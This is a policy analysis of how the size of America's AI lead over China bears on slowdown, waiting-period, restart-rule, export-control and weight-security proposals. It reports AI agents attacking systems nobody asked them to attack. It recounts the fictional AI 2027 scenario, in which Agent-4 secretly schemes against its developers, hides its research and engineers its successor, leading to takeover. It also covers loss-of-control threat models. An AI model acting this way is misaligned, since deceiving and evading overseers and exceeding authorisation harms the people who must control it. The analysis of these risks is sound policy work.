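Dario Amodei makes the best-known case for using some of the lead to improve safety. In September Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to study. Amodei cited an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide this time without America losing its lead.

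The unstated assumption is that America's delay would be shorter than its lead. With a lead of about six months, a delay of a year or two, whether from stopping or only slowing down, would put China ahead unless China slowed too.

Amodei plans to slow China with export controls and by trying to coordinate with Beijing. China might also slow down on its own if it depends on copying American models, and automated research may already have extended the real lead beyond the published six months. Any of these could make the plan work, though a six-month lead alone would not be enough.

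Others want to extend a long lead. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's policy head, told the Senate that the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The best reason for this view is that the leading countries can shape the rules for the technology, and Anthropic does not trust the Chinese Communist Party to write them.

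This argument assumes that a lead in AI turns into lasting influence before the rival catches up or reacts. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead has to be in, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Also, if the goal is the largest possible lead, no estimate of the lead, however long, would justify using any of it for safety. A government that wanted to follow both Amodei and Chhabra would have to decide how many months of lead were enough.

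### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, goes further and argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want America to race usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs and ask what else follows from them.

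America could lose the security and democracy it was racing to protect even if it won the race. If China's leaders understood that America was about to gain a decisive advantage, they would have a strong reason to sabotage the project or start a war before it succeeded. A system powerful enough to defeat China's armed forces might also be powerful enough to overpower the people who built it, and a race would leave them less time to prevent that. Even if the builders kept control, a few officials or executives would command a force that courts, voters and legislatures could not resist.

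Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Trust, with the help of verification, can solve a trust dilemma but not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

The argument is most persuasive against racing with a long lead, because China has more reason to attack the closer America comes to victory. It is weaker on whether the dilemma is one of trust. That depends on how bad and how likely leaders think a disaster would be, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. A president who thought the chance of losing control was 1% could accept everything Katzke and Futerman assume about military power and still prefer to win.

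A supporter of racing could also reply that a weapon can be powerful enough to destroy its owners and still be under their control, as nuclear weapons are. But nuclear weapons don't make plans, and Amodei's example of the swarm suggests AI agents can already pursue aims their developers did not give them. Someone who doubts that AI would bring a decisive advantage avoids the trap but loses the main reason to race.

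### If the lead is short

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, draws the opposite lesson from a close race and wants the government to regulate AI lightly so that American companies can stay ahead. When Kimi K3 took first place in a public test of web page design, Sacks called it "concerning" and warned that America could lose, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Leavy (2026) made a similar argument against Amodei's September essay in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

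There is a serious argument for this position. If safety rules delay American companies by more than their lead, a Chinese company will reach the dangerous capability first, without following those rules. America would then have given up its lead without making the world any safer.

The argument assumes that the rules would use up much of the lead. Marcus replies in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap, but not because America regulates AI too much. The delay also varies greatly between rules. A requirement to assess risks before training might delay development by days, while a ban on automated research could delay it by years. Someone who objects to a rule because the lead is short should be able to estimate how many weeks of delay it would cause.

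Sacks also thinks the danger is small. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks compared fear of AI with fear of climate change and said there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe, but accepted that Anthropic's Mythos model was comparable to a cyber weapon. If the danger is small, moving fast adds little risk, and America should hurry whether its lead is two months or eighteen. Sacks drew the same conclusion from DeepSeek R1 in 2025. News about Chinese models makes the case for speed sound more urgent, but the disagreement is over how large the risk is.

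The AI Futures Project favors negotiating with China because the slowdown it considers necessary would last far longer than America's short lead. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show Beijing that America is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

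This assumes that Beijing would respond before the lead ran out, which Jake Sullivan's comments give reason to doubt. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom" on safety, and rejected the idea that American killer robots would be any better than Chinese ones. But he did not think China was ready for an agreement on pacing, even though the two countries would eventually have to negotiate. If he is right, an American pause could use up six months of lead before serious talks began.

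The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests starting with smaller steps, such as exchanges of AI research and a shared way to define urgent safety concerns. Neither requires America to stop first. But they would do little to slow anyone down, so they make more sense for someone who thinks there are still years to negotiate than for someone who expects automated research in 2027.

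### Amodei's waiting period

In November Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but called for a law to slow the most advanced companies. The law would require them to assess risks, accept outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

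The most original part is a limit on how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. After a company built a much more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help develop the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent a chain of models that build their successors without human understanding, while still allowing routine uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data.

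The company would lose less than 60 to 90 days each time, because it could keep working with its previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days costs:

W × (1 − 1/s)

With a 75-day wait, a new model that made research 20% faster would set the company back about 12 days. The delay would be about 37 days for a model that doubled the pace of research, and 60 days for one that made it five times as fast. The rule therefore causes little delay at first, and more as AI takes over more of the research. An official could adopt it without first working out how much AI was speeding up research.

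The delays add up over several generations of models. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's simulation, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a wide range, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If China kept its pace, an American-only rule could use up most of a six-month lead by the second milestone.

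Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved staff to security work, where they fixed more than 18,000 problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The newspaper attributed the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to commercial pressure.

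Lifland's simulation suggests that the six-week training delay matters much less than the 14-day wait. Keeping up the 14-day wait throughout would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. The training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more if the simulation's estimate is too low, because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on which activities stop, as well as on how long it lasts.

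In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. Even if six more generations of Claude remained before the dangerous level, waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks. That is a fair criticism of 14 days as a safety measure, but the comparison includes only one car, and the hard question is what to do if a rival keeps going.

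Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He and Amodei had argued about this before. In August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed the leading AI companies, and that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

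Amodei has the stronger argument about the waiting period, which would bind only the companies with the most capable models and give those behind them time to catch up. The charge is more plausible for testing and audits, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

### Limits on capability and a letter from employees

On the day Amodei's plan appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, in which AI companies would agree on how far their models may exceed human ability and go further only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

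If all companies kept to such a limit, they would not need to know who was ahead. But if Chinese developers refused to join, Washington would again have to estimate how soon one of them would pass the limit. A common measure might help, because companies could apply it to internal models as well as released ones. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. An unreliable measure would weaken both the limit and any estimate of the lead based on it.

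In July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies had asked for something more modest. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Building such tools doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, so it makes sense whether China is two months behind or eighteen. Having them ready would also let a government act sooner if it later decided it had to. The letter carries some weight because many signatories would presumably lose money in a slowdown, but it leaves open when to use the tools.

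### How a two-month lag decides a vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional account of a race between OpenBrain, the leading American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. It shows how an estimate of DeepCent's lag could factor into a real decision.

In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, which OpenBrain is using to speed up its research, in February 2027. By August, China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. AI makes research ten times as fast in China and 25 times as fast in America. Both governments conclude that a small lead in AI could soon become a large military advantage.

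In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. The researchers want to stop using it and go back to an older model. Managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause might let China take the lead. After someone leaks the warning to the press, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

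The researchers tell the committee that years of progress are now happening in weeks, and that continuing to trust Agent-4 could lead to an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. America could slow down safely if it sabotaged the Chinese project or quickly negotiated a treaty, but both seem extreme and unlikely. The story then splits into two endings.

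In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a few quick fixes. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims. By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's leader, who fears both America and the technology, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The race continues, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone.

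In the second, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside experts join the safety team and discover that Agent-4 has been hiding its research, so OpenBrain shuts it down. The replacement is easier to understand but makes research only 20 times as fast, down from 70 times with Agent-4. To protect its lead, the government closes the other leading American projects and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. America eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee and strikes a deal with the Chinese side over resources in space, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025).

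The estimate of China's lag is the same in both votes, but the second committee chooses to slow down because public anger and fear of Agent-4 persuade two members to change sides. In the first ending, American leaders also find a reason to continue whatever the size of the lead. Within about a month, they reject a pause because China is only two months behind, then reject bargaining because it is three months behind.

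The two-month figure also leaves out two American advantages. At the research speeds in August, DeepCent would need two and a half months to match one month of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. American companies outside OpenBrain also held half the world's compute, which the government could use to make up for a slowdown.

*AI 2027* is fiction, and it assumes that Agent-4 is dangerous and that China is two months behind. The disastrous ending was written first, and a more hopeful one was added later. The endings therefore can't show how likely either outcome is. The story is also a poor guide to uncertainty about the rival, because the characters' beliefs about the lag turn out to be correct. A real committee might hear estimates ranging from one to twelve months and have no way to decide between them.

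### What its authors have since revised

In November 2025 the group added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI. Their median forecasts, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Their next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), assumed that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not intervene.

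After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again. In its November update, it concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz notes that the speed-up METR measured is several months ahead of the original story, in which the overall pace of progress roughly doubles in March 2027.

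The group's advice has changed more than its forecast dates. It did not recommend either ending of its first scenario, but *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do. Thomas Larsen wants superintelligence to take perhaps a decade to develop instead of one year, with a "verified slowdown" in the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In this plan, countries make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They also adopt what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", which would deter cheating by putting each side's chips at risk. America would deliberately give up its lead, so officials would not need to know how far ahead it had been. But they would have to worry much more about secret projects, because a country that cheated could start from the latest published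 research.

### Protecting weights and restricting chips

Some policies make sense over a wide range of possible leads. Protecting model weights is the clearest example, because it preserves the lead without slowing safety work. If China needed two months to get a stolen model running, as in the earlier example, theft would save it no time if the internal lead were two months, but 16 months if the lead were 18 months.

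In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain responds to the theft by closing most of the fast connections out of its data centres. This limits the flow to about 1.3 megabytes a second, so that copying the ten-terabyte file of its next model would take more than three months. The limit slows research only a little, but it cannot stop an employee from describing a simple algorithm to a spy. OpenBrain also makes its personnel checks stricter. As a result, it loses some foreign researchers and dismisses people who care about safety, because it fears they will talk to the press.

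Export controls on chips slow the rival instead of the leader. If they cut China's pace by a quarter, China would need a third longer to reach America's present level, whether it would otherwise have taken two months or 18. The controls therefore add little time when the lead is short, and they take a while to work because China can keep using the chips it has.

CNAS (2025) dates American controls on chip-making equipment to 2019 and on AI chips to 2022, with stronger versions in each of the next three years, and warns that smuggling has eroded the lead. Sullivan said in October that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. If he is right, those channels provide about nine-tenths of China's effective supply, and enforcing the existing rules might do more than writing new ones. Sullivan helped design the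 controls under President Biden, so he has a reason to blame leaks for their weaknesses.

Export controls do harm when the estimate is wrong. They cost American companies sales and encourage China to build its own chip supply. They may also raise the danger of war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of America's AI chips. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks propose a blockade or invasion of Taiwan to remove an advantage that China cannot match.

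### Fixed pauses, restart rules and offers

A pause of fixed length is easy to announce and check, but its length doesn't change with what the government learns after the pause begins. It can therefore outlast a short lead or leave most of a long one unused.

A restart rule tied to the rival's progress adjusts the length of the pause to the size of the lead. Suppose both countries had been advancing at the same pace and America stops. It promises to resume when it sees a Chinese model as good as America's best model was four months before the stop, and it learns of Chinese progress two months late. If the lead was eight months, China reaches that level after four months and America finds out after six, with a two-month lead left. If the lead was 18 months, the pause lasts 16 months and again leaves a two-month lead. If the lead was only two months, America already has the evidence on the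 first day and doesn't stop.

When America resumes, its remaining lead is the four-month margin minus the two-month detection lag, whatever the original lead was. Officials no longer have to guess the lead, but they have to know how long detection takes. If it takes five months, America will be a month behind when it resumes. A rule based on released models would be especially easy to defeat, since China could keep its best model secret.

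America risks little by offering to slow down only if China does. It loses nothing if China refuses, as long as it has not stopped first, and if China agrees but cheats, it loses only the time it takes to detect the cheating. Pausing before negotiating, as Lifland proposes, is a stronger signal, but it gives up some of America's lead before China has promised anything.

The table below compares these policies on the assumption that China continues at America's former pace, except in the rows on theft and chips. The waiting period comes from Lifland's estimate for the later milestone, and the other figures follow from the examples above.

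| Policy | True lead of 2 months | True lead of 8 months | True lead of 18 months | Cost if the estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect weights | Theft would save China nothing | Prevents a loss of 6 months | Prevents a loss of 16 months | Money and some research speed; underestimating the lead means underspending on security |
| Chip controls that cut China's pace by a quarter | Lead grows to 2.7 months | Grows to 10.7 months | Grows to 24 months | Lost sales and more hostility for little gain if the lead is very short |
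| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 1.5 to 3 months behind | 3 to 4.5 months ahead | 13 to 14.5 months ahead | China overtakes if the lead is shorter than the total delay |
| Three-month stop | 1 month behind | 5 months ahead | 15 months ahead | Defeat if the lead is too short, wasted safety time if it is long |
| Restart rule with a four-month margin | No pause, 2 months ahead | 6-month pause, 2 months ahead | 16-month pause, 2 months ahead | Little, unless detection is slower than expected |
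| Joint stop, if China cheats for 2 months | Level | 6 months ahead | 16 months ahead | Larger losses if cheating takes longer to detect |

Protecting weights is the safest choice in the table because it never puts America behind. But it does the least to prevent an accident, because a well-guarded company can still rush. The restart rule allows the most time for safety work when the lead is long and none when it is very short. A cautious government would want that, but the rule depends on evidence that China has good reason to hide.

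A government could deal with that by ending the pause on a fixed date unless inspectors or shared tests showed that China was still far enough behind. Hiding progress would then bring the American restart closer instead of delaying it, so Beijing would have a reason to open its laboratories. The drawback is that America might resume dangerous work simply because it had learned nothing about China.
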